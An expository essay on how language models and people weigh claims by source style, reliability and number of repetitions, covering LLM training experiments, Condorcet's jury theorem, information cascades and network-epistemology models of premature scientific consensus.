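Style can also affect what a model learns when it has no other information about a writer. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. They wrote one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in a different style, such as a novel's ("Once upon a time..."). Each set appeared in five biographies. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on all the biographies and tested which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

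| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it doesn't come from matching the style of the question. It ranged from 80% for dates of birth to 55% for employers. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media 77% of the time, while a Chinese model from DeepSeek did so 57% of the time. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference than smaller ones.

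To find out where the preference comes from, Li and colleagues invented newspapers that the model could not have seen before. For some of the people, they added plain biographies that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. They then tested the model on other people, about whom the two groups disagreed and for whom there were no added biographies. The model preferred the newspapers that had agreed with the majority about the first set of people. It had almost no preference when both groups had equal support. The effect appeared even when the sources differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

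The same method could undo the original preference for newspaper style over novel style. The preference disappeared when the facts given in each style had equal support, and it reversed when those in novel style had nine supporting biographies for every one supporting those in newspaper style. Li and colleagues infer that models favour formal text because its content usually agrees with the rest of the pretraining text. They could not test this in pretraining because it would have been too expensive, and all their biographies were synthetic.

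A model will therefore probably give a minority hypothesis a little more weight if it appears in a journal article than if it appears in a forum post. The experiments compared styles at equal frequency, so they don't show how many forum posts it would take to cancel out one article. The extra weight comes from how often similar-looking texts agreed with the majority on other matters, not from the article's evidence, so a well-written article that repeats the old ratio of bacteria to human cells gets it too.

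### Learning which sources help

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied a related effect, in which a model learns more from a source whose earlier statements helped it predict other text. They call this implicit meta-learning. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is implicit because no part of the training procedure is designed to produce it.

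Their experiment has two stages, and the main version uses Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. In the first stage, the training text gives famous people meaningless aliases. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while separate documents contain questions and answers about "xyz", such as her occupation (queen). Each definition starts with one of two tags, which are random strings of six letters. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never do. For example, if "abc" is defined as Socrates with the unreliable tag, the answers about "abc" describe someone else.

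The second stage introduces new aliases and contains only definitions. A third of them have the reliable tag, a third have the unreliable tag, and a third have a new tag. Because this stage has no questions, nothing in it rewards the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, even though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

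*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as an inference. On this view, the model has seen what each source stated and what turned out to follow, and the source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest, as one possible mechanism, that the first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a reliable definition also pushes the related answers in the right direction. They found some support for this in the model's training updates, but no conclusive explanation.

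The effect has several other weak points:

- It is small on the main test, and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights.
- When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. On that test, it seems to have learned distrust of the bad source more than trust in the good one.
- It mostly depended on word order. On the direct test, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.
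- It weakened as the model processed more examples in each training step, and all but vanished when a step covered nearly the whole dataset. The model's general performance fell as well, which makes the cause hard to isolate.
- All the datasets were artificial. Real sources don't carry a fixed six-letter tag, and few are always right or always wrong.

When the researchers made the tags slightly less dependable, so that they were right for 95% of people, the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable source's tag better than correct definitions with the unreliable source's tag. A minority hypothesis from a respected source could therefore get more weight than its frequency would suggest, but a correct claim from a source with a poor record might be learned less well than a respected source's mistake.

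Here, a source's record means how well it helped to predict the rest of the corpus. If the rest of the corpus repeats an error, a source that states the error will have a better record than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could gain credibility this way when enough text appears to support them. Developers might avoid the problem by labelling sources using judgements of reliability that don't come from the corpus.

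### What is true and what sounds true

A model can learn what sounds true from cues such as style and past agreement with the majority. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on what sounds true or on facts they have learned. They used checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model.

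Each prompt began with claims that were obviously true or false and already labeled, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The true claims were also the ones that sounded true, so the model could continue the list by either standard. It then had to judge claims for which the two standards give different answers. One set contained 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Another contained 277 items on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

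During training, the model went from judging by truth back to judging by what sounds true, and later returned to judging by truth. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and found it in several other tests. In one, the prompt contained sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

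The swings don't seem to be noise. Over the same stretch of training, the model's results on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single extra training step hardly changed its answers, which suggests the changes build up over many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings on the number-sequence tests but didn't remove them. Larger models used the deeper standard more often, but they too went back to the shallower one on harder tasks.

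Wen and colleagues think that simple patterns, which a model learns early, compete with more general ones for its limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind the model follows. In a small trial with the number-sequence test, they could steer the model towards either kind by choosing its next training text. However, a checkpoint that did well on one test often did badly on another, so a model doesn't simply switch between a truthful state and a superficial one.

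A model that has learned from the majority's text will usually treat a well-supported minority hypothesis as false. Whether it accepts the hypothesis could then depend partly on when its developers happened to stop pretraining. Some differences between checkpoints persist through later training. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same post-training in mathematics, and the one that had done better on their tests scored 36.3% on difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for the other. However, they did not repeat the test of surprising truths after post-training, and in other studies post-training has made models more truthful about well-known misconceptions.

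## When the number of people asserting a claim is evidence for it

Much of what a language model learns makes it more likely to give the answer that most of its training text supports. This would make it more accurate if majorities were usually right, and Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, suggests that large majorities nearly always are under certain conditions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

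The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann state its two conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Every voter must have the same probability of being right, and it must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one was right doesn't change the probability that another was. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

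For an odd number of judges $n$, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 judges are each independently right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for nine such judges and 60% for one.

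The theorem gives the chance of a correct majority before anyone votes. After the vote, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular answer is correct. If the odds start even, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. The result therefore depends on the difference in votes between the two sides, not on their shares. A vote of 6 to 4 gives odds of $1.5^2$, or 2.25 to 1. A vote of 60 to 40 gives $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. A language model that copied the proportions in its training text would assign the leading answer a probability of 0.6 in both cases. So even where counting is justified, an answer's share of the documents is the wrong probability to assign to it.

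If each judge is worse than chance, adding more judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. People can easily be worse than chance on a particular kind of question, such as when most of them learned the same mistake at school.

The condition of equal ability matters too. If an expert who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Weighting the votes by Bayes' rule avoids this loss of accuracy. The expert's opinion is worth odds of 9 to 1 and the two colleagues' joint opinion only 2.25 to 1, so the expert's view should prevail even when both disagree with her.

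### How many judges a crowd is worth

Judges who tend to make the same mistakes are worth fewer than their number. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two judges' successes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each judge's success has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of $n$ judges who are right has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

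With $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At a correlation of 0.1, 101 judges count for 101/11, or about nine.

| Correlation between judges | Effective number out of 101 | How often such a majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 51 | 93% |
| 0.1 | about 9 | 73% |
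| 0.3 | about 3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

As $n$ grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches $1/r$, so a million judges with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only ten independent ones. When the judges are worse than chance, dependence makes a correct majority more likely. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a group equivalent to nine independent judges reaches a correct majority 27% of the time, compared with 2% for 101 independent judges.

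Judgments can be correlated even when the judges never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann list common causes that can affect people who vote in secret, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or even a hot, noisy room. The fourteen studies behind the revised count of gut bacteria shared such a cause, since all of them measured stool.

The effective number is only a rough guide because it ignores whether the shared influence usually helps or misleads. Suppose the evidence is clear on three-quarters of questions, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. The average is still 60%. But a majority of 101 will be right on nearly all the clear questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, or 75% overall, and adding judges won't improve on that. Suppose instead that judges are right 75.5%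 of the time on half the questions and 44.5% on the other half. The average is again 60% and the correlation is 0.1. The formula gives 73% for how often the majority is right, but the true figure is 57%, slightly worse than a single judge.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. It requires judges to be independent once the shared influences are fixed. It also requires their probability of being right, given those influences, to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Of the two examples, only the first meets the second requirement. When both requirements hold, larger groups still do better, but the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it is neutral.

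They also explain why Condorcet's conditions seldom hold together. Judges who share evidence are independent only within a set of cases that all have the same evidence. In some of these sets the evidence is misleading, as when a witness lies convincingly, and the judges will be wrong more often than right. Averaged over all cases, the judges are right more often than wrong, but their judgments are correlated again.

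### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers disagree about how much numbers matter when people take their opinions from one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the novice has already taken the guru's opinion into account, he argues, the agreement of a thousand followers should not change her view any further.

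Let $X$ be the fact that the guru believes a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ the fact that a follower believes it. The evidence from both together is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the evidence from the guru alone. If a follower always agrees with him, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1, so the follower adds no evidence. A follower who repeats only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions also adds none, as long as the percentage is the same for true opinions and false ones. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

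A second believer adds evidence only if he is more likely to share the first believer's view when it is true than when it is false. This might be because he saw the event himself or ran his own experiment. He might also have heard the first believer's reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and found that they failed. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, who are expected to criticise one another. But a smaller group's opinion can carry more weight than a larger group's if the smaller group is more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

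In a simple case from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, a student taking an exam peeks at the answers of her classmates Beth and Chad. Suppose that Beth is right five times out of six and that, before looking, the student thinks two answers are equally likely. How strongly Chad's agreement supports Beth's answer depends on how he reached his own.

| How Chad reached the same answer | Odds that the answer is right |
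|---|---|
| He copied Beth without checking | 5 to 1 (83%) |
| He copied Beth, but would have caught half of her mistakes | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| He worked alone and is as good as Beth | 25 to 1 (96%) |

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that people who wholly depend on others add no evidence, and gives a qualified defence of judging a claim by how many people assert it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his main argument with the example of a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of meteorologists, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. If several sensible people rely on the same meteorologist, that is a reason to trust her.

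Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013. She distinguishes someone who parrots a source from someone who relies on it "autonomously", by considering whether the source is reliable and whether the claim fits with what else he knows. She argues that an autonomous believer's agreement adds support even if his belief rests entirely on the source. She thinks a parrot's agreement adds none because he is irrational and therefore not the source's equal, so she sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

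Followers of this kind can add support for a claim, but only up to a limit. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). If rain and no rain also seem equally likely initially, a forecast of rain raises the listener's credence in rain to 70%. Then an acquaintance who knows nothing about the weather, but who repeats good forecasters 80% of the time and guessers 20% of the time, repeats the forecast. That raises the listener's credence to 82%, and a second such acquaintance, who has judged the forecaster separately, raises it to 88%. No number of these acquaintances can raise it above 90%, because their repetition is evidence only that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are still wrong 10% of the time.

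Coady and Lackey are therefore right that followers can add evidence, but Goldman's equation already allows for it. To a listener who is unsure about the forecaster, the acquaintance is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. The most that followers can add depends on how good their source could be. Many researchers repeated the ten-to-one ratio of bacteria to human cells, and they may have had good reason to trust the journals they took it from, but they couldn't make the estimate more reliable than its 1972 source.

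Barnett argues against Lackey that some rule about dependence is necessary even among equally rational people. Suppose there are two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a chicken female from its head movements, while millions of others judge it male from its strut. All of them are rational and none has copied another, but an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and it is no more reliable than Dawn's.

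On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. This covers the chicken case, and also a case in which Dawn adopts whichever answer is most common among three friends. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a good review article may be the best single document to read on a question, but counting it alongside the studies it reviews counts those studies twice.

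Coady also defends rumours. He argues that people tend to pass on what they find plausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has survived many people's judgement and usually deserves more belief. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts the argument about meta-expertise but not this one. What people find plausible depends on what they already believe. In medieval Europe, the false rumour that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely among people who hated Jews, and its spread was no evidence for it. The same objection applies to a corpus. If writers repeat a figure because it fits with other figures they have read, they will repeat a familiar error and reject a correction.

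Deference can also improve a group's judgement. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that the presence of opinion leaders does not settle whether voters are independent, and that following leaders can sometimes make a majority more reliable. For example, if 101 independent judges are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right only about 58% of the time. If each judge instead has a 50% chance of copying a leader who is right 80% of the time, the majority nearly always agrees with the leader and so is right about 80% of the time. The group is more accurate, but its vote provides little more information than the leader's opinion alone.

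### Information cascades

People can also repeat one another even when each of them has evidence and reasons well. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, a 1992 paper by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, begins with an example in which a hundred diners choose between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Each then receives a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner sees him go to A and infers what his tip was. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the initial belief and goes to A as well. The third diner can tell that the second would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice and reasons just as she did. The same is true of every later diner, so all hundred go to A.

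Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch developed a similar model in the same year and called the process an informational cascade. People choose between two options in turn. Each has a private signal that is right, say, 60% of the time, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two choose the same option, the third does best to choose it too, even if his own signal points the other way. His choice then reveals nothing about his signal, so the fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

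When each person's signal is right 60% of the time, about 37% of cascades settle on the wrong option. If an observer sees a thousand people in a row make the same choice, the odds that it is right are only 12 to 7, or about 63%, because only the first two choices carried information. If all thousand had announced their signals instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Such a cascade is easy to break. Anyone whose own evidence is right more than 63% of the time has reason to follow it against the crowd, and others who know how good that evidence is can learn from her choice. A cascade therefore depends on people seeing one another's conclusions without the reasons, which is how most text presents a claim. A textbook that gives the number of bacteria in the body rarely includes the measurements. (Publishing the evidence doesn't guarantee the right result either, since researchers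 who share everything they find may still stop testing a theory too soon.)

### Ninety documents against ten

Suppose a corpus contains a hundred documents on a question with two possible answers. Ninety repeat a single study that supports the majority answer, and the remaining ten report four independent studies that support the other answer. Each study's result is three times as likely if the answer it supports is right as if the other answer is right. A reader considers both answers equally likely before seeing any evidence.

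The majority's single study multiplies the odds of its answer by 3, and the rival's four studies multiply the odds of theirs by $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3$, or 81. The odds for the rival are therefore

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{3^4}{3} = 27 \text{ to } 1$$

That gives the rival a probability of about 96%. Someone who goes by each answer's share of the documents instead gets odds of 9 to 1 for the majority answer, as does a model that matches the proportions in its text. Treating each document as a separate study is even worse, because it gives the majority answer odds of $3^{80}$ to 1, a number with 39 digits.

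The result does not depend heavily on the starting assumptions. A reader who initially favoured the majority answer by 9 to 1 should still end up favouring the rival by 3 to 1. The single study would have to favour the majority answer by 81 to 1 to match the other four. If those four were correlated at 0.5, they would count as roughly 1.6 independent studies, and the evidence would still favour the rival by about 2 to 1.

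The result is much more sensitive to whether the other 89 documents merely repeat the claim. If each of their writers had checked it separately, and was only 4% more likely to repeat it if it was true than if it was false, the combined effect would cancel out the rival's lead. So a reader can't dismiss a large majority just because most of its members did little checking. But small checks add up this way only if they are independent, and if all 89 writers looked the figure up in the same handbook, their agreement counts as only one check.

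A reader also has to know that the four studies are the only ones. Suppose researchers had run four more, each favouring the majority answer by 3 to 1, but had not published them. Counting these would change the odds from 27 to 1 for the rival answer to 3 to 1 against it.

### What else changes the count

How many documents assert a claim also depends on what people bother to write and publish.

Syndication raises the number of times a claim appears without adding sources. If three hundred newspapers print a news agency's report, one reporter has still done all the checking. Removing copies and near-copies from a corpus solves part of the problem, but an article that retells the report in new words will usually remain.

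News outlets cover surprising claims more than corrections. Suppose a striking result would attract two hundred articles whether or not it was true, and a failed attempt to repeat it attracts five. The two hundred articles are almost no evidence that the result is true, while the five are stronger evidence that it is false, because there would probably have been fewer of them if it were true.

The language of a text matters because a corpus can contain far more documents in some languages than in others. For example, most of the documents about an Estonian village festival might be in English and rely on one guidebook, while the people who attend the festival write in Estonian. Adding up documents across languages would then give the guidebook's claims more weight than the attendees' claims.

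Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results more readily than others. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that doesn't work, using the usual threshold, which gives a false positive in one such test in twenty. On average, one team will find an effect by chance. If that team publishes and the other nineteen don't, the only published study will favour the drug.

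People rarely write down what is obvious, such as that a house has a floor. Most sheep are white, but writers are more likely to mention a sheep's colour when it is black, and the use of "black sheep" for a disreputable relative adds to the mentions. A low count is therefore poor evidence against a claim that nobody had any reason to make.

### When counting is a good shortcut

Suppose a hundred visitors to a museum write online that it closes on Mondays, and three write that it doesn't. Counting works well here because each visitor has probably stood at the door or read the notice on it, and people are rarely mistaken about a locked door. Someone who had found the museum open on a Monday would also have been about as willing to mention it. The main thing to check is whether the three reports are the most recent, since the opening hours may have changed.

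Rumours at work can meet similar conditions. Alexandra cites research which found that they tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they circulate. Alexandra points out that the subject often matters to the people who pass the rumour on, that several of them may know relevant facts, and that in a small, stable group they know who is reliable. These conditions are much harder to meet in a large web corpus, where a reader often can't tell who wrote a page or whether a mistake would have harmed its writer.

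Readers often don't know how a group of writers reached their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume sources are independent until they have evidence to the contrary. That default is reasonable when a few strangers agree about the way to the station, but much less so for a corpus of web pages, because copying is so common on the web. Goldman thinks numbers may be a fair guide when nearly all the experts agree and there is reason to think they are somewhat reliable and independent, but not when the two sides are closer to even.

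But near-unanimity can suggest that the sources are not independent. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, about 40 should disagree with the rest. If none do, either the question was much easier than assumed or the judges did not reach their answers separately. Everyone can agree that a museum closes on Mondays because that is easy to find out. The number of bacteria in a human body is hard to measure, so when thousands of documents give the same round figure, copying is the more likely explanation.

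## How a community of careful researchers can settle on the wrong theory

Researchers who copy nobody, publish every result and reason correctly can still agree on the worse of two theories, because their beliefs affect which experiments they run. A reader who suspects copying can check how many independent tests support a claim, but this doesn't help if researchers stopped testing too soon.

Network epistemology, the study of how patterns of communication affect what a group believes, has a standard model of this problem. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published it in 1998. In one of their examples, African farmers choose between a crop whose yield they know and a new seed whose yield they don't. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied the model to scientists choosing between theories or methods.

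### The model, step by step

Suppose that doctors have long treated a disease with a method that works for half of their patients. A new method is either slightly better or slightly worse, and they don't know which. The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Each doctor starts with a credence, picked at random between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
2. Each doctor uses the method she thinks is better on a fixed number of patients.
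3. She learns her own results and those of certain colleagues. Who hears from whom is the network.
4. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule, using all the results she has heard. Results from the old method change nothing, since everyone already knows how well it works.
5. The doctors go back to step 2, until either all of them use the old method or all have a credence above 0.9999 that the new one is better.

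Suppose the new method's success rate is $0.5 + \varepsilon$ if it is better and $0.5 - \varepsilon$ if it is worse. By the updating rule, which Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022) set out in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, $k$ successes in $n$ trials multiply the odds that it is better by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Suppose a new method succeeds in either 55% or 45% of patients. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. If the method succeeds in 11 of 30 patients, there are eight more failures than successes, so the odds are divided by about five. A doctor who began with a credence of 0.8 in the higher rate ends with one of 0.45 and goes back to the old method.

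If every doctor goes back to the old method, nobody produces any more evidence about the new one, so nobody's credence changes again. If the new method is better, they have reached a premature consensus. The doctors can't make the opposite mistake in this model, because when the new method is worse, those who use it keep getting poor results until they give it up.

The doctors in the model are short-sighted, because they never try a method they think is worse just to learn about it. They also learn only from results, not from what a colleague's choice of method might reveal about evidence they haven't seen.

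In a 2010 version, Zollman let the new method's success rate be anything from 0 to 1. Each researcher's opinion about the rate is a beta distribution, written Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$). She reasons roughly as if she had already seen $\alpha$ successes and $\beta$ failures, and her estimate of the rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After $s$ successes in $n$ new trials, her distribution becomes Beta($\alpha + s$, $\beta + n - s$).

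### Three researchers and thirty patients

Suppose the old method is known to work 50% of the time. The new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows this. Three researchers each start with a Beta(3, 2) prior for the new method, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.6, so each tries it on ten patients. They see 2, 3 and 6 successes.

| Results a researcher knows | Successes | New distribution | Estimate | Next round |
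|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets | 11 of 30 | Beta(14, 21) | 0.40 | Old method |
| Only the first | 2 of 10 | Beta(5, 10) | 0.33 | Old method |
| Only the second | 3 of 10 | Beta(6, 9) | 0.40 | Old method |
| Only the third | 6 of 10 | Beta(9, 6) | 0.60 | New method |

If the three pool their results, they all arrive at an estimate of 0.4 and permanently stop using the better method. If the third researcher hasn't heard from the others, her estimate stays at 0.6 and she keeps testing. She would also have stopped if she had heard from just one colleague, because her estimate would have fallen to 0.44 with the first colleague's results or 0.48 with the second's.

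Her further work can correct the error, but slowly. If 55% of her later patients recover, she will need more than 70 of them to bring the pooled estimate back above one half.

A total as low as 11 happens only about 3% of the time. But a group that pools its results stops after any total below 15, which happens 23% of the time. A researcher who sees only her own ten patients stops 26% of the time, so she is slightly more likely to go wrong than a member of the group that pools. If all three researchers work separately, however, the chance that they all stop after the first round is under 2%. Pooling makes each researcher a little more accurate, but it also makes all three much more likely to go wrong at the same time.

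Separation helps only if the researchers eventually share their results. Otherwise, the unlucky ones would stay with the old method no matter how much evidence the third collected.

Zollman gives a similar example with four researchers, two of whom initially favour the new method and test it. If both get mildly discouraging results and report them to everyone, all four end up favouring the old method, even though the new one is better. The probability of this is 0.16. If the more confident of the two had not heard the other's result, her credence would have fallen only from 0.66 to 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

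### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Bala and Goyal proved that an infinite line of people, each of whom sees only their two neighbours' results, will settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. They then added a small "royal family" whose results everyone sees. The whole population can then settle on the worse option, because a run of unlucky results in the family can mislead everyone.

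Zollman tested whether the same thing happens in small groups. He made the new method the better one and simulated each network 10,000 times. In a ring (he calls it a cycle), each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one member also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The ring found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring.

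The complete network did worse than the wheel, even though only the wheel has a dominant member. Zollman concludes that the harm comes from the number of connections, not from some researchers having more of them than others.

He also ran every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible connections that exist, and denser networks succeeded less often. Success rates were all between 80% and 90%, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible connections.

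To see why, Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many researchers changed methods in the complete network. When only one researcher still used the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. In a sparse network, unlucky results reach only a few researchers, and the others go on testing. But good results also spread slowly, so the group takes longer to agree. This is a case of transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rival methods and then gives way to agreement.

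### The history of peptic ulcers

Zollman's 2010 paper used the history of peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, to show that something similar had happened in medicine. In the usual account, doctors had attributed ulcers to either excess acid or bacteria since the late nineteenth century. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Researchers dropped the bacterial explanation and focused on acid for three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

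On this account, nobody behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and a researcher who read it had good reason to pursue the acid theory. Zollman suggested that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or found it convincing.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether researchers were still working on the bacterial theory when Palmer published. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, they searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed 162 of them. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those listed them among other factors. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's study, so the study can't have been the main reason they abandoned it.

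Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons why researchers settled on the wrong theory of ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and later researchers couldn't reproduce their results. One early bacteriologist, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started around the mouth and recommended surgery to remove its sources. An operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion helped many patients, and the high rate of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress. Many researchers also believed that several causes worked together, so they weren't choosing between just two theories.

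The count covers only one language, one database and eleven years, and it may miss some papers on bacteria because software had assigned many of the subject labels. It also doesn't show that 145 papers supported the acid theory, since a paper can mention acid for other reasons. But the researchers read each mention of bacteria in context, and four papers out of 162 is very few.

They also doubt that a widely read mistake would spread as easily as the usual account assumes. Palmer cited an earlier study that had warned that the kind of stain Palmer used was unsuitable. A result that reaches more people also reaches more people who might notice its flaws. The model leaves this out because its researchers always accept one another's results without question.

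Without the ulcer case, the harm that Zollman attributes to too much communication has no clear historical example. Radomski and colleagues found it hard to think of a replacement. Scientists also neglected Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift for a long time, but not mainly because a misleading result had spread too widely. Ulcer researchers did leave the better theory almost untested for decades, but their case doesn't show that fewer connections between them would have prevented this.

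### When fewer connections help

Zollman (2007) wrote that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever the difference between the two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the ring's advantage is often too small to detect. Zollman's simulations used success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the better method's rate from 50.1% to 70%, the size of the group from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round from one to several thousand. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times.

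The table shows what they found for ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round. The last column, calculated from the binomial distribution, gives the chance that one researcher's results in a single round point towards the worse method.

| Success rate of the better method | Ring's advantage over the complete network | Chance that one round misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | Largest | 46% |
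| 51% | Under 2 percentage points | 25% |
| 52.5% | None | 5% |

When the difference between the methods is tiny, a round of 1,000 trials is little better than a coin toss at identifying the better one, and a complete network spreads misleading results to everyone. When the difference is larger, almost every round favors the better method, so there are very few misleading results to contain. The three researchers in the worked example faced a hard problem, even though the new method worked 55% of the time, because they had only ten patients each. If each had treated 1,000, each would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the new method succeed less than half the time.

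Larger groups also need less protection against settling on the wrong theory, since they collect more data. With 100 researchers and success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring. Someone waiting for the better treatment would probably prefer the complete network.

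Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer connections improve accuracy only when the rival theories are nearly equal, the group is small and each batch of data is small. They never saw the ring do worse in this model, so Zollman's ordering may hold by margins too small to measure. But more connections are better in related models where researchers often try the method they think is worse, or where some researchers are biased.

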